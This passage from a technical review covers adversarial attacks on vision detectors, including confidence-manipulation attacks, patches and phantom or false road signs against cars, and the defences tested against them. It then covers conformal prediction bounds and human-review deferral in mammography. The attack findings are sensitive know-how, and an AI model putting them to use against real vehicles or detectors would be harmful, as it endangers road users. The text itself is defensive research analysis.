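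The researchers attribute these errors to the training data. A projected pedestrian has the outline and colours of a real one, and the detectors had apparently never trained on projections labelled as fake. The tests used hardware from 2020 or earlier, so they are poor evidence of how current cars would react.

### Changing the score but not the answer

An attack on confidence is harder to notice because the detector's accuracy stays the same. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) lowered a classifier's confidence in its correct answers and raised its confidence in its wrong ones, without changing any answer.

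One of their targets was SelectiveNet, a classifier designed to reject uncertain cases. On CIFAR-10 it accepted about 78% of the images, and 0.67% of its accepted answers were wrong. An attack that changed pixels by about one brightness level in 255 raised that error rate to 8.29%. The network's accuracy over all images was still 93.5%, so its error rate would have been lower, at 6.5%, if it had accepted every image.

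Ensembles resisted attack better than single networks but still failed badly. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all thresholds. Under an attack of similar strength, this rate rose from 7.0% to 43.7% for a single network and from 6.4% to 27.9% for an ensemble of five. Monte Carlo dropout helped only a little, and more passes made no difference.

To use this attack, an attacker must know which answers are correct, and this limits its use on a large scale. Galil and El-Yaniv note that an attacker could get this information from another accurate model. An attacker who only wants to raise the scores of one class, whether or not the answers are right, doesn't need this information.

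Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied attacks that lower scores, raise them, randomise them or cause the greatest possible miscalibration. The greatest possible error has a simple formula. With $K$ classes, the winning class always has a probability of at least $1/K$. The worst case therefore gives correct answers a score of about $1/K$ and wrong answers a score of 1. If the accuracy is $q$, the calibration error is

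$$q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) + (1-q) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}.$$

A classifier with ten classes and 90% accuracy could thus have an error of 91 points without a single changed answer.

Real attacks did less damage than this, but the damage was still large. On German traffic signs, an attack lowered a classifier's average confidence from 0.98 to 0.59, while its accuracy stayed at 97%. If a system sent every low-scoring sign to a person, this attack would be an effective way to overload the reviewers. Lowering a score by ten points was easier than raising it by ten.

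Programs that look for manipulated images were less reliable against these attacks. One had an AUROC of 0.99 for an ordinary attack on the traffic signs, but 0.83 when the attack only lowered scores and 0.50, no better than guessing, when it raised them. The 0.50 may be partly because the scores were already close to 1, so the attack had little to change. When attackers had full access to the network, the same program still detected most of the manipulated signs.

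### Patches and false road signs

Those experiments used classifiers. The largest recent comparison for object detectors, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested 11 patch defences, mostly against patches that hide people. The attackers had full access to the detectors. Without a defence, average precision for people was 30.7 across 11 detectors, and only 4.6 for Deformable DETR.

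The best defence, NutNet, raised the average to 76.5 by covering image regions that differ from ordinary image data. Another defence, PAD, reached 76.1 but took about 30 seconds per image. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels over 400 metres in that time. But NutNet lowered average precision from 65.1 to 63.7 on YOLOv7, the detector that resisted the patches best. The results may not hold for the latest detectors, because YOLOv7, the newest YOLO model in the comparison, dates from 2022.

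Attacks on whole cars have been much less successful. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks against four popular car models, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, the attacks did work every time against certain functions.

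One likely reason is that these cars remember a sign once they have detected it, until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it has to succeed only once. If there are $n$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{create}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

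If a car has ten moments to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects, an attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in only 35% of drives, because it has to work at all ten. An attack that creates a false sign just 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in 65% of drives, because it has to work only once. These figures assume the moments are independent, but successive camera frames are similar, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, the memory that protects a car from missing a stop sign also makes it more likely to act on a hallucinated one. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the four cars, so the low success rate they found does not show that the cars resist such attacks.

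A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), did try false signs. It describes images that recognition systems accept as signs but most people do not, and illustrates their effect on commercial systems from leading car brands. Of the people surveyed, 21% saw one of these images as a normal sign, compared with 68% for an older attack that included the word "STOP". That difference affects what counts as a detector error, because a car that stops for an object most drivers would also read as a stop sign has made an understandable mistake.

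### Adversarial training

Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks by including them in its training. For each image $x$ with label $y$, a program looks for the small change $\gamma$ that does the most damage, and training then reduces the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\gamma\| \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\gamma), y\bigr)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's numerical values, $L$ is the loss and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. This covers small changes to pixels. It is a different defence from teaching a detector that foreign objects are background, and Wu and colleagues regard the two as complementary.

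Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, measured how well it protects calibration. Their attacks changed the model's confidence scores but not its answers. The table gives the calibration error in points, and the last column shows the error under the most harmful of four attacks.

| Images and training | No attack | Under attack |
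|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, standard | 3.7 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 9.0 | 13.5 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 3.1 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 20.7 | 25.6 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training prevented most of the damage from the attack, but more than doubled the error on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated without an attack than the standard network was under attack. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images, because the network learns to ignore useful details that are easy to alter.

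Galil and El-Yaniv found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack. This does not necessarily contradict the ImageNet result, because they measured whether correct answers scored higher than wrong ones, while Emde and colleagues measured calibration.

Obadinma and colleagues tested a defence that needs less computation and raises low confidence scores after the network has produced them. It did best overall among the methods they compared, though the attacks remained effective. It relies on the classifier usually being right, so it would also raise a justified low score on a blurred pedestrian or a zebra. It is therefore a poor choice where low scores are supposed to alert a person.

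### Certified bounds on calibration

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against untried attacks, whereas a certificate covers every change up to a stated size. Emde and colleagues build their certificates on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and combines the network's answers. A small change to the original image can shift the combined result only by a limited amount, so the method gives a radius $R$ within which the answer cannot change, and lower and upper limits for its score.

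They use these limits to calculate the worst possible Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a correct answer has a confidence of 0.9, which an attack could move to between 0.7 and 0.97, and a wrong answer has a confidence of 0.4, which an attack could move to between 0.2 and 0.65. Without an attack, the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.16)/2, or 0.085. In the worst case, the attack lowers the first confidence to 0.7 and raises the second to 0.65, which increases the Brier score to 0.256.

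The expected calibration error is harder to bound because a changed score can move to a different bin. Emde and colleagues search numerically for the worst arrangement. The search may miss the true maximum, so the result, which they call approximate, is not a strict guarantee. They also train networks against inputs chosen to damage calibration. The results below are for CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the better of two versions of this training.

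| Radius | Answers certified as correct | Worst-case error, adversarial training | Worst-case error, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3 | 41.3 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4 | 47.1 |

The new training lowered the worst case by up to nine points without reducing certified accuracy, but by only one or two points on ImageNet. Even the improved figures are weak assurances. At a radius of 1, the network is guaranteed to be correct on little more than a third of the images, and its scores could still be off by 47 points on average.

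The radii are also tiny. Each radius is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, a distance of 1.73, which is more than the largest radius in the table. A printed patch changes the image far more. Separate certificates exist for patches, but Zheng and colleagues note that these hold only if the patches' size and number stay within an assumed limit. Smoothing is also slow. The tests used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

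### Checks of light, context and depth

A defence can instead look for signs that an object is not physically real. Nassi's team built GhostBusters, a set of four small networks that examine a detected road sign's brightness, surface and surroundings, and the apparent depth of the scene as the car moves. A fifth network combines their outputs. A phantom sign on a brick wall might have the right shape but show the texture of the bricks and have no signpost.

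GhostBusters, which combines several networks, caught 99.4% of projected signs at a setting that rejected no real signs in the test data, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign. When the researchers attacked the networks directly, the combination was on average over 50 percentage points more accurate than any one of them alone.

The test therefore showed no loss of accuracy, but it was narrow. The test and training images came from the same night-time drives past nine projection surfaces. The defence could reject more real signs in daylight, in rain or in a city absent from the training data. The depth check is also less useful for signs than for pedestrians, because real signs are flat. The defence covers only projections and screens. A printed false sign on a post could pass all four checks, because it reflects light normally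 and stands where a sign should.

### Fixed attacks and real attackers

Researchers often test a defence with a collection of attacks made before the defence existed. Such a test can overstate how well the defence withstands attacks, because the collection may leave out more damaging ones. The worst damage found in the test is therefore a minimum for what an attacker could do, but people can easily mistake it for the maximum.

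Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, substantially bypassed existing patch defences. Complex or randomised defences held up better, as did those based on properties that all patches share. Training on a wider range of patches improved existing defences by about 15 points of average precision, which suggests that they had overfitted to the attacks they were originally trained on.

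Real attackers, however, can do less than researchers can on a computer. They rarely have a car's software, and they cannot control the weather or the viewing angle. In photographs of printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that the detector's average precision rose from 60% close up to 85% at nine metres, and that attacks weakened in brighter light. Attackers also risk being caught. In an earlier version of the phantom study, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) suggested that this risk explained why nobody had yet encountered such attacks on driver assistance outside research.

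This reply is strong for hidden road signs, where tests on four car models support it, but weaker for false detections. A false sign may need to work for only a moment, and a projection leaves no object for investigators to find. Physical limits also matter less if the attacker can practise on the same model of car or camera, because a method that works in one place in 30 is enough for an attacker who can choose the place. A manufacturer that wants to rely on those limits should therefore test both false and hidden signs on the complete car, and let the testers adapt their attacks to its defences.

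## Error bounds from conformal prediction and their conditions

Conformal prediction bounds a detector's average error, whereas certificates against attack cover the worst case, but only for tiny changes to an image. The method works with any trained detector. It widens the output, for example by adding a second possible label or enlarging a box, so that the output contains the truth at a rate the engineer chooses, such as 99%. Calibration makes scores match frequencies but doesn't guarantee a chosen error rate. The conformal bound holds however bad the detector is, even for small samples, but it depends on where the data come from.

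### From a calibration set to a prediction set

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) focuses on split conformal prediction, the most widely used version. It has four steps for a classifier.

1. Engineers set aside $n$ labelled images that the model did not train on. This is the calibration set.
2. They give each image a nonconformity score, which is high when the model's output fits the true label badly. A common choice is one minus the probability the model gave to the true class. If the model gave a real pedestrian a probability of 0.9, the nonconformity score is 0.1.
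3. They choose an error rate $\alpha$, sort the $n$ nonconformity scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This value is the cutoff $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new image, the software outputs every class whose nonconformity score would be at most $\hat{q}$. These classes form the prediction set.

With $n = 999$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the rank is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990, so the cutoff is the 990th smallest score. If that score is 0.96, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.04. An image with probabilities of 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.07 for "cyclist" and 0.03 for "statue" gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. Sets tend to contain one class for clear images and several for ambiguous ones.

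### Why the bound holds

The proof needs one assumption, that the $n$ calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable. This means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from the same source. The new example's nonconformity score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $n+1$ among all the scores, assuming no ties. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when that rank is at most $k$, so

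$$P(\text{set contains the true label}) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

This probability is called coverage. Rounding up raises it above the target by less than $1/(n+1)$. In the example, coverage is exactly 990/1,000.

The proof does not depend on the detector's quality, which instead affects the size of the prediction sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the nonconformity scores were random noise, each set would be a random selection of classes, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

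Very low error rates need many calibration examples, because rank $k$ exists only if $n$ is at least $1/\alpha - 1$. For $\alpha = 0.0001$ that means 9,999 examples, and even then the cutoff is the highest nonconformity score in the calibration set. With only 999 examples, the formula gives rank 1,000, which doesn't exist, so the software has to output every class for every image.

For rare targets, ordinary coverage is as uninformative as accuracy, because a program that always outputs "no gun" would score almost perfectly. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on images of guns alone. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the resulting guarantee label-conditional coverage. With 999 gun images and $\alpha = 0.01$, the prediction set leaves out "gun" for at most 1% of guns on average. A second cutoff, calibrated on images without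 guns, bounds how often the set leaves out "no gun" for such images. Neither bound depends on how common guns are, but the share of alerts that are correct does. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 for guns would require 9,999 labelled images, all of guns.

### Bounding the share of objects missed

A street scene with ten pedestrians is rarely just right or wrong, because the detector may find eight of them. Conformal risk control therefore bounds an expected loss, such as the share of objects missed in an image. It adjusts a setting $\lambda$, where a higher value means more cautious output. The loss $L_i(\lambda)$ on image $i$ must lie between 0 and a maximum $B$, must never rise as $\lambda$ rises, and must reach zero at the most cautious setting. Engineers then choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

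$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\lambda) + B\right) \le \alpha.$$

The added $B$ allows for the worst possible loss on the new image. If the images are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new image is at most $\alpha$.

Suppose the loss is the share of pedestrians missed, so that $B = 1$, and engineers want it to average at most 5%. With 999 calibration images, the losses can total at most 49. If they total 80 at a score threshold of 0.5, 52 at 0.3 and 46 at 0.2, the engineers have to use 0.2. The average loss at 0.3 is 5.2%, which is slightly too high.

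A detector can fail to meet the requirement of zero loss at the most cautious setting. If it has no box on a pedestrian at any threshold, lowering the threshold cannot make it detect that pedestrian.

### Which boxes to keep, how large and with which classes

Even when an object detector's network produces a box for an object, the detector can discard the box, make it too small, or assign it the wrong class. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate setting for each of these errors.

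| Setting | What it controls | Example of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Score threshold | Which boxes the detector keeps | Shortfall of boxes, as a share of the real objects |
| Margin | How much larger each box becomes | Share of the objects' area outside their boxes |
| Class cutoff | Which classes each box carries | Share of objects whose class is missing from the set |

The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a share of the box's size. A margin of 10% on every side turns a box of 40 by 100 pixels into one of 48 by 120. A fixed margin of 10 pixels on every side would make little difference to the box around a nearby pedestrian, but would double the width of a 20-pixel-wide box around a distant one.

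Engineers must set the threshold before the margin, because the right margin depends on which boxes remain. But if they chose both in turn on the same images, the calibration images would no longer be interchangeable with the new one, and the proof would fail. Sequential conformal risk control avoids this by calculating two thresholds. The first assumes the worst loss on the new image, and the detector uses it in operation. The second assumes no loss on the new image, so it is slightly less cautious, and engineers use it only to calibrate the margin and the class sets. This keeps the bound valid with a single calibration set.

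Andéol and colleagues tested the method on COCO, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. They allowed a loss of 2% for the number of boxes, 5% for position and 5% for class. For DETR, the measured losses were 1.8% to 1.9% for the number of boxes, 4.5% to 5.1% for position and 5.1% for class. The researchers attribute the small excesses to sampling. The bound therefore held about as well as we could expect, even though the images came from a set that may have influenced the choice of model, which would violate the theory's assumptions.

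The outputs were less satisfactory. DETR kept 19 to 26 boxes per image, depending on the loss, while COCO images contain about seven objects on average. The size of the boxes and class sets depended heavily on the rule for pairing real objects with predicted boxes when calculating the losses. The table gives the best results for each pairing rule at a combined target of 10%. Stretch is the square root of the factor by which a box's area grows, so a stretch of 2 doubles its sides. COCO has 80 classes.

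| Rule for pairing objects with boxes | Stretch | Classes per box |
|---|---|---|
| Closest position | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Best match in class | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of position and class | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| Generalised intersection over union | 29.1 | 46.8 |

Pairing by position alone can select a well-placed box with the wrong class, and the class set must then be very large to include the right one. The mixture was the only rule that kept both the stretch and the number of classes moderate, but a box with nearly nine possible classes is of little use to a car. At a combined target of 20%, the mixture gave a stretch of 1.04 and an average of 0.91 classes per box, so some boxes had no class.

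At the 20% target, YOLOv8 kept fewer boxes per image than DETR (10 to 15, against 14 to 24), but its boxes needed a stretch of 2.56 under the most lenient position loss, while DETR's needed almost none.

None of these bounds limits false alarms. A detector can meet all three by drawing more and larger boxes, including boxes around things that are not there. Andéol and colleagues could not generally extend their method to precision, because precision can rise or fall as the threshold drops. They cite a study on counting ovarian follicles that bounded precision and recall together with a different method based on multiple statistical tests. A bound on false alarms is possible, but a supplier who advertises a conformal guarantee for a gun detector may not have provided one.

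The bounds also limit error measured against the labels, which may be wrong. In one photograph of two zebras, DETR drew a correct box around each and a third around both. Andéol and colleagues trace this to COCO's annotators, who sometimes drew an extra box around a whole group. If such labels appear in only some images, the margins needed to cover them can become too large to be useful.

### Safe object detection with YOLOv11

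A newer experiment shows how much the output depends on what engineers choose to bound. In *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems*, Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) ran the small detector YOLOv11n on 3,205 COCO images of pedestrians, vehicles and traffic-related objects. The detector ranks up to 100 boxes per image by score, and the method decides how many of the top-ranked boxes to keep. An object counts as covered if one of the kept boxes has the right class and contains at least 60% of the object's area.

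For each calibration object, the direct method finds the score at which the list first covers the object, then calculates the conformal cutoff from these scores. The baseline bounds the largest gap between predicted and actual coverage over every possible list length. This also ensures that the objects are covered, but it is a stronger condition than necessary. Each method had one version that used the same cutoff for every image and one that adjusted the cutoff using features of the detector's output. The researchers set target coverage at 90%, used 70% of the images to learn the adjustment, 20% for calibration and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

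| Method | Objects covered | Boxes kept, mean | Boxes kept, median | Share of image inside boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, same cutoff | 90.0% | 12.4 | 6.2 | 38% |
| Direct, adjusted | 90.0% | 17.3 | 3.3 | 38% |
| Baseline, same cutoff | 95.2% | 82.8 | 100 | 58% |
| Baseline, adjusted | 95.1% | 50.1 | 41.0 | 45% |

The direct method reached its target almost exactly, while the baseline with a single cutoff usually kept the entire list. The adjusted direct method kept about three boxes for a typical image but far more for a minority of images, which raised the mean number of boxes. This is useful if a person or a slower program can examine the difficult images.

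The result still falls far short of what a car needs, since one object in ten remained uncovered. Bao and colleagues also left out objects smaller than 0.1% of the image, which in a 640 by 480 pixel image excludes a pedestrian 10 pixels wide and 30 high. They calibrated on objects rather than whole images, so a photograph of a crowded street contributes many data points. Objects in one photograph share its light and camera, so they are not strictly exchangeable with objects from other photographs. This appears to have done little harm here, since the measured coverage was 90.0%.

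### An average over calibration sets

A coverage of 99% is an average over both new images and the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. A hospital has only one calibration set, and if that set is unrepresentative by chance, the cutoff can be too lenient. With 999 independent examples and $\alpha = 0.01$, about one calibration set in 20 gives a true error rate above 1.6%. With the minimum of 9,999 examples for $\alpha = 0.0001$, about one in 20 gives an error rate more than three times the target, because the cutoff depends on a single extreme example.

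More calibration data reduce this variation. Other methods bound the error rate with high probability for the particular calibration set engineers have. However, *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) notes that those guarantees are still averages over new inputs.

### When the data are not exchangeable

Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10.5% in fog. If 5% of the calibration images are foggy, the overall miss rate is 1%, as guaranteed. In a winter month with fog half the time, the miss rate rises to 5.5%. The guarantee no longer applies, because it requires new images to come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

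Video can subtly break the assumption that calibration data and new data are exchangeable. Successive frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from one drive contain far less information than 10,000 separate scenes, and a cutoff based on the drive's frames may fail on the next road. An attacker who chooses the input breaks the assumption completely.

Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee also doesn't hold for unfamiliar objects. If a detector has a class for horses but not zebras, no prediction set for a zebra can contain the right answer. Engineers can use conformal prediction to set the threshold of an out-of-distribution filter, which guarantees that the filter rejects at most a chosen share of familiar inputs. That guarantee doesn't limit the share of unfamiliar objects that the filter accepts.

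### Every failure at night

Even with exchangeable data, a detector can meet a 99% guarantee while all its errors fall in one type of scene. If a car's detector is calibrated on 999 images with a 99% target, nine of the nonconformity scores lie above the cutoff. If 100 of the images show night scenes and all nine failures are among them, the error rate is 9% at night and zero by day. If only ten of the images show night scenes and all nine failures are among those, the error rate at night is 90%.

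When conformal prediction bounds the overall error rate at $\alpha$, a group that makes up a share $\delta$ of the inputs can have an error rate as high as $\alpha/\delta$. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25.

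A useful guarantee of 99% coverage for each individual input is impossible without further assumptions. Vovk proved this, as did Lei and Wasserman, and Barber and colleagues review the proofs. The proofs apply to numerical predictions from inputs that vary continuously, such as a patient's measurements. A calibration set then almost certainly contains no example identical to the new one. Without assumptions about how the true values of similar inputs are related, the calibration data cannot rule out any value for the new input, so only intervals of infinite average length guarantee the coverage. Digital images are finite in number, but exact repeats are too rare to help.

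A weaker aim is to guarantee coverage for every group above a certain size. Engineers can do this by lowering the overall error rate to $\alpha\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate allowed within each group and $\delta$ is the minimum share of inputs a group must make up. For 99% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of the inputs, they would set the overall rate to 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 examples and produces much larger prediction sets. Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better if the groups can be arbitrary.

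### Groups, weights and running corrections

These proofs rule out protection for every conceivable group, but not for groups named in advance. Engineers can calibrate separately for day and night, for example, and the guarantee then holds within each. This is the best reply to the night-time example, but it requires that someone thought of the group before calibration, that the software can tell which group a new image belongs to, and that each group has enough examples. At $\alpha = 0.01$, the minimum is 99 per group. At $\alpha = 0.0001$, dividing the images by day or night, three kinds of weather and two kinds of road creates 12 groups, which together need about 120,000 images. Failures within the night group could still concentrate on pedestrians in dark clothes.

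Barber and colleagues also allow overlapping groups, giving each input the largest correction that any of its groups requires. This works only if the family of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. A natural way to define a group is as all the images within some distance of a given image. If that distance compares all 1.8 million values of a 1000 by 600 colour image, and there are fewer than about 900,000 labelled images, their theorem rules out any real improvement over simply tightening the overall error rate, provided we treat pixel values as continuous.

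A better nonconformity score can spread errors more evenly across groups without defining them in advance. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple score tends to give hard groups too little coverage and easy groups too much. They recommend adaptive prediction sets, which add classes in order of probability until the total reaches a calibrated cutoff. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and a cutoff of 0.9, the set contains the first three classes. Adaptive sets often help, but they don't guarantee any particular coverage at night. According to *Conditional predictive inference*, Zhang and Candès obtain an approximate guarantee for individual inputs by assuming that the nonconformity scores follow a mixture distribution.

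When the mix of inputs has changed, engineers can weight the calibration examples to match the new mix. Angelopoulos and colleagues devote a chapter to such methods. In the fog example, where fog has gone from 5% to 50% of the images, each foggy image would count ten times and each clear image 0.53 times. This assumes that engineers know the new proportions and that the new foggy images are as difficult as those in the calibration set. About 50 of the 999 calibration images would then carry half the total weight, so the cutoff would depend heavily on them. Weighting could not help if the calibration set contained no foggy images.

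Online versions drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the cutoff after every result:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(e_t - \alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last set left out the truth and 0 if it did not, and $\gamma$ controls the size of the steps. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, an error raises the cutoff by 0.0495 and each success lowers it by 0.0005, so 99 successes cancel one error. Over a long period the error rate approaches 1% for any sequence of inputs, even one that an opponent has chosen. But the correction comes only after errors have happened, and the average can still conceal a cluster of failures every evening.

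The online method also needs the true answer soon after each prediction. A weather forecaster gets it the next day, but when a car drives past a pedestrian it failed to detect, the error usually goes unrecorded, and a hospital may not find out for months that a scan showed a tumour. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whose scans raised an alert, many missed tumours will never be recorded, and the software will lower its cutoff as though it had read those scans correctly.

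## Abstention and human review

A prediction set that contains both "gun" and "no gun" doesn't settle whether to raise an alarm, so a person has to decide. Engineers can plan for this by letting the detector abstain, which means deferring low-confidence cases to a person. Deferral can greatly reduce errors, but only if the detector's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong and the person can correct its mistakes.

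### Chow's rule and the risk–coverage curve

Selective prediction adds a selection function $g$ to a model $f$. For each input $X$ with true answer $Y$, $g(X)$ is 1 if the system accepts the model's answer and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = P(g(X) = 1), \qquad \text{selective risk} = P(f(X) \ne Y \mid g(X) = 1).$$

Coverage here means the share of cases the model decides itself, which is unrelated to the coverage of a conformal prediction set. Selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

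C. K. Chow worked out the best selection rule in papers on character recognition from 1957 and 1970. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's answer is correct, $C_E$ the cost of an error and $C_R$ the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs $(1-p)\,C_E$ on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

$$p < 1 - \frac{C_R}{C_E}.$$

If an error is 50 times as bad as a review, the model should defer every case in which its confidence is below 98%.

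When misses and false alarms are not equally harmful, the rule gives two thresholds. The school example earlier used invented penalties of 1 for a glance at an image, 1,000 for an armed response to an innocent student and 10,000 for a missed gun. If reviewers never made mistakes, the program should act by itself only to dismiss an image when the probability of a gun is below 0.01% or to call the police when it is above 99.9%, and a person should see everything in between. Review also delays the response to a real gun, and including a penalty for that delay would narrow the range sent to review.

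Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities. If only 70% of the answers scored 0.99 are correct, the system will still accept them. Testers can check how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones by drawing a risk–coverage curve. They rank the cases by confidence and plot the selective risk at each level of coverage. For a useful model, the risk falls as coverage falls. Temperature scaling a gun detector's scores doesn't change this curve and only helps engineers choose a point on it.

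Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and engineers defer the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence. The last column assumes that reviewers get 50 of those 1,000 wrong.

| Where the model's errors are | Errors deferred | Errors kept | Error rate in the other 9,000 cases | Total errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly in uncertain cases | 120 | 80 | 0.9% | 130 |
| Mostly in confident cases | 20 | 180 | 2.0% | 230 |

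In the bottom row, deferral works no better than picking 1,000 cases at random. The system makes more errors than the model did alone, because the reviewers add 50 errors and correct only 20.

In object detection, a rule that defers low-scoring boxes to a human reviewer won't flag a pedestrian the detector missed, because there is no box to defer. Abstaining on whole images can help, but the system then needs some other sign that an image is difficult.

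### Learning when the person does better

Chow's rule treats every human review as equally valuable, although people also find some cases harder than others. Learned deferral instead estimates whether the model or the human reviewer is more likely to be right on each case. If the model has a 70% chance of being right about a scan and the radiologist has a 60% chance, deferring to the radiologist makes an error more likely, even though the model is unsure. Deferring helps when those chances are 95% and 99%, even though the model is fairly confident.

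CoDoC is an early medical example from Google, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023). CoDoC learns from past cases using only the AI model's score, the clinician's decision and the confirmed diagnosis, so a hospital doesn't have to retrain the model or share its images. It finds the score ranges in which clinicians did better than the model, and defers new cases in those ranges to a clinician. On past mammograms from the United Kingdom, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, without missing more cancers.

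Because CoDoC relies on the score, it can't single out a confident error. If the model is nearly always right about scans scored 0.02, CoDoC will leave all of them to the model, including the rare one that shows a tumour. CoDoC also assumes that clinicians will perform as they did in the past. They may do worse on a workload of only difficult scans, or better if they have more time for each one.

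### Mammograms that AI reads alone

Breast screening offers the best evidence on deferral, because many European programmes already have two radiologists read every mammogram and keep records of which women turned out to have cancer. The Radiological Society of North America's summary *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports a study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues of a strategy in which AI reads a mammogram alone only when it is confident. The study used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women from Utrecht in the Netherlands between 2003 and 2018. These included 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening.

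The AI model gave each examination a probability of malignancy and an uncertainty value. The researchers chose one of several uncertainty measures, the entropy of the mean probability for the most suspicious region. When uncertainty was low, women with a low probability of malignancy were cleared and those with a high probability were recalled for more tests. Two radiologists read all the other examinations. The researchers used half of the women to set the thresholds and the other half to test them.

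The AI model was certain about 38% of examinations, which cut the radiologists' workload to 61.9%. The recall rate was 23.6 per 1,000 examinations, compared with 23.9 for ordinary double reading, and the detection rate was 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 6.7. The model's AUROC was 0.96 when it was certain and 0.87 when it was uncertain, so the uncertainty measure separated easy cases from hard ones.

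Three of the cancers show how deferral works and how it can fail. The AI model alone would not have recalled any of the three women. Two had malignancy scores of 40 and 44, with uncertainty values of 0.86 and 0.98, so the hybrid strategy would have sent them to radiologists. The third, in a 52-year-old woman, had a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. It was the only screen-detected cancer that the hybrid strategy would have missed through the AI model's decision. Radiologists also found this case difficult, as the first had judged the breast normal and the second had disagreed.

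One confident miss is a good result, but the test half contained only about half of the 332 detected cancers, too few to rule out a small loss in cancer detection. The study also used past readings, so it could not measure how radiologists would behave if they knew they were reading only mammograms that the AI model had low confidence on.

RSNA notes that the AI model would have made 19% of the recall decisions without a radiologist, although most women want at least one radiologist to look at their examination. The researchers suggested a variant, quoted by AJMC, in which AI alone clears the examinations it confidently rates as low-probability and radiologists read all the others. If the AI model makes 19% of 23.6 recalls per 1,000, radiologists would read only about four or five more examinations per 1,000 under this variant.

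Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) have since tested something close to this variant in a prospective trial of 31,301 women in Spain, enrolled between March 2022 and January 2024. They applied two strategies to the same mammograms. One was standard double reading. In the other, the program classified low-risk examinations as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The second strategy reduced the workload by 63.6% and raised the detection rate from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000.

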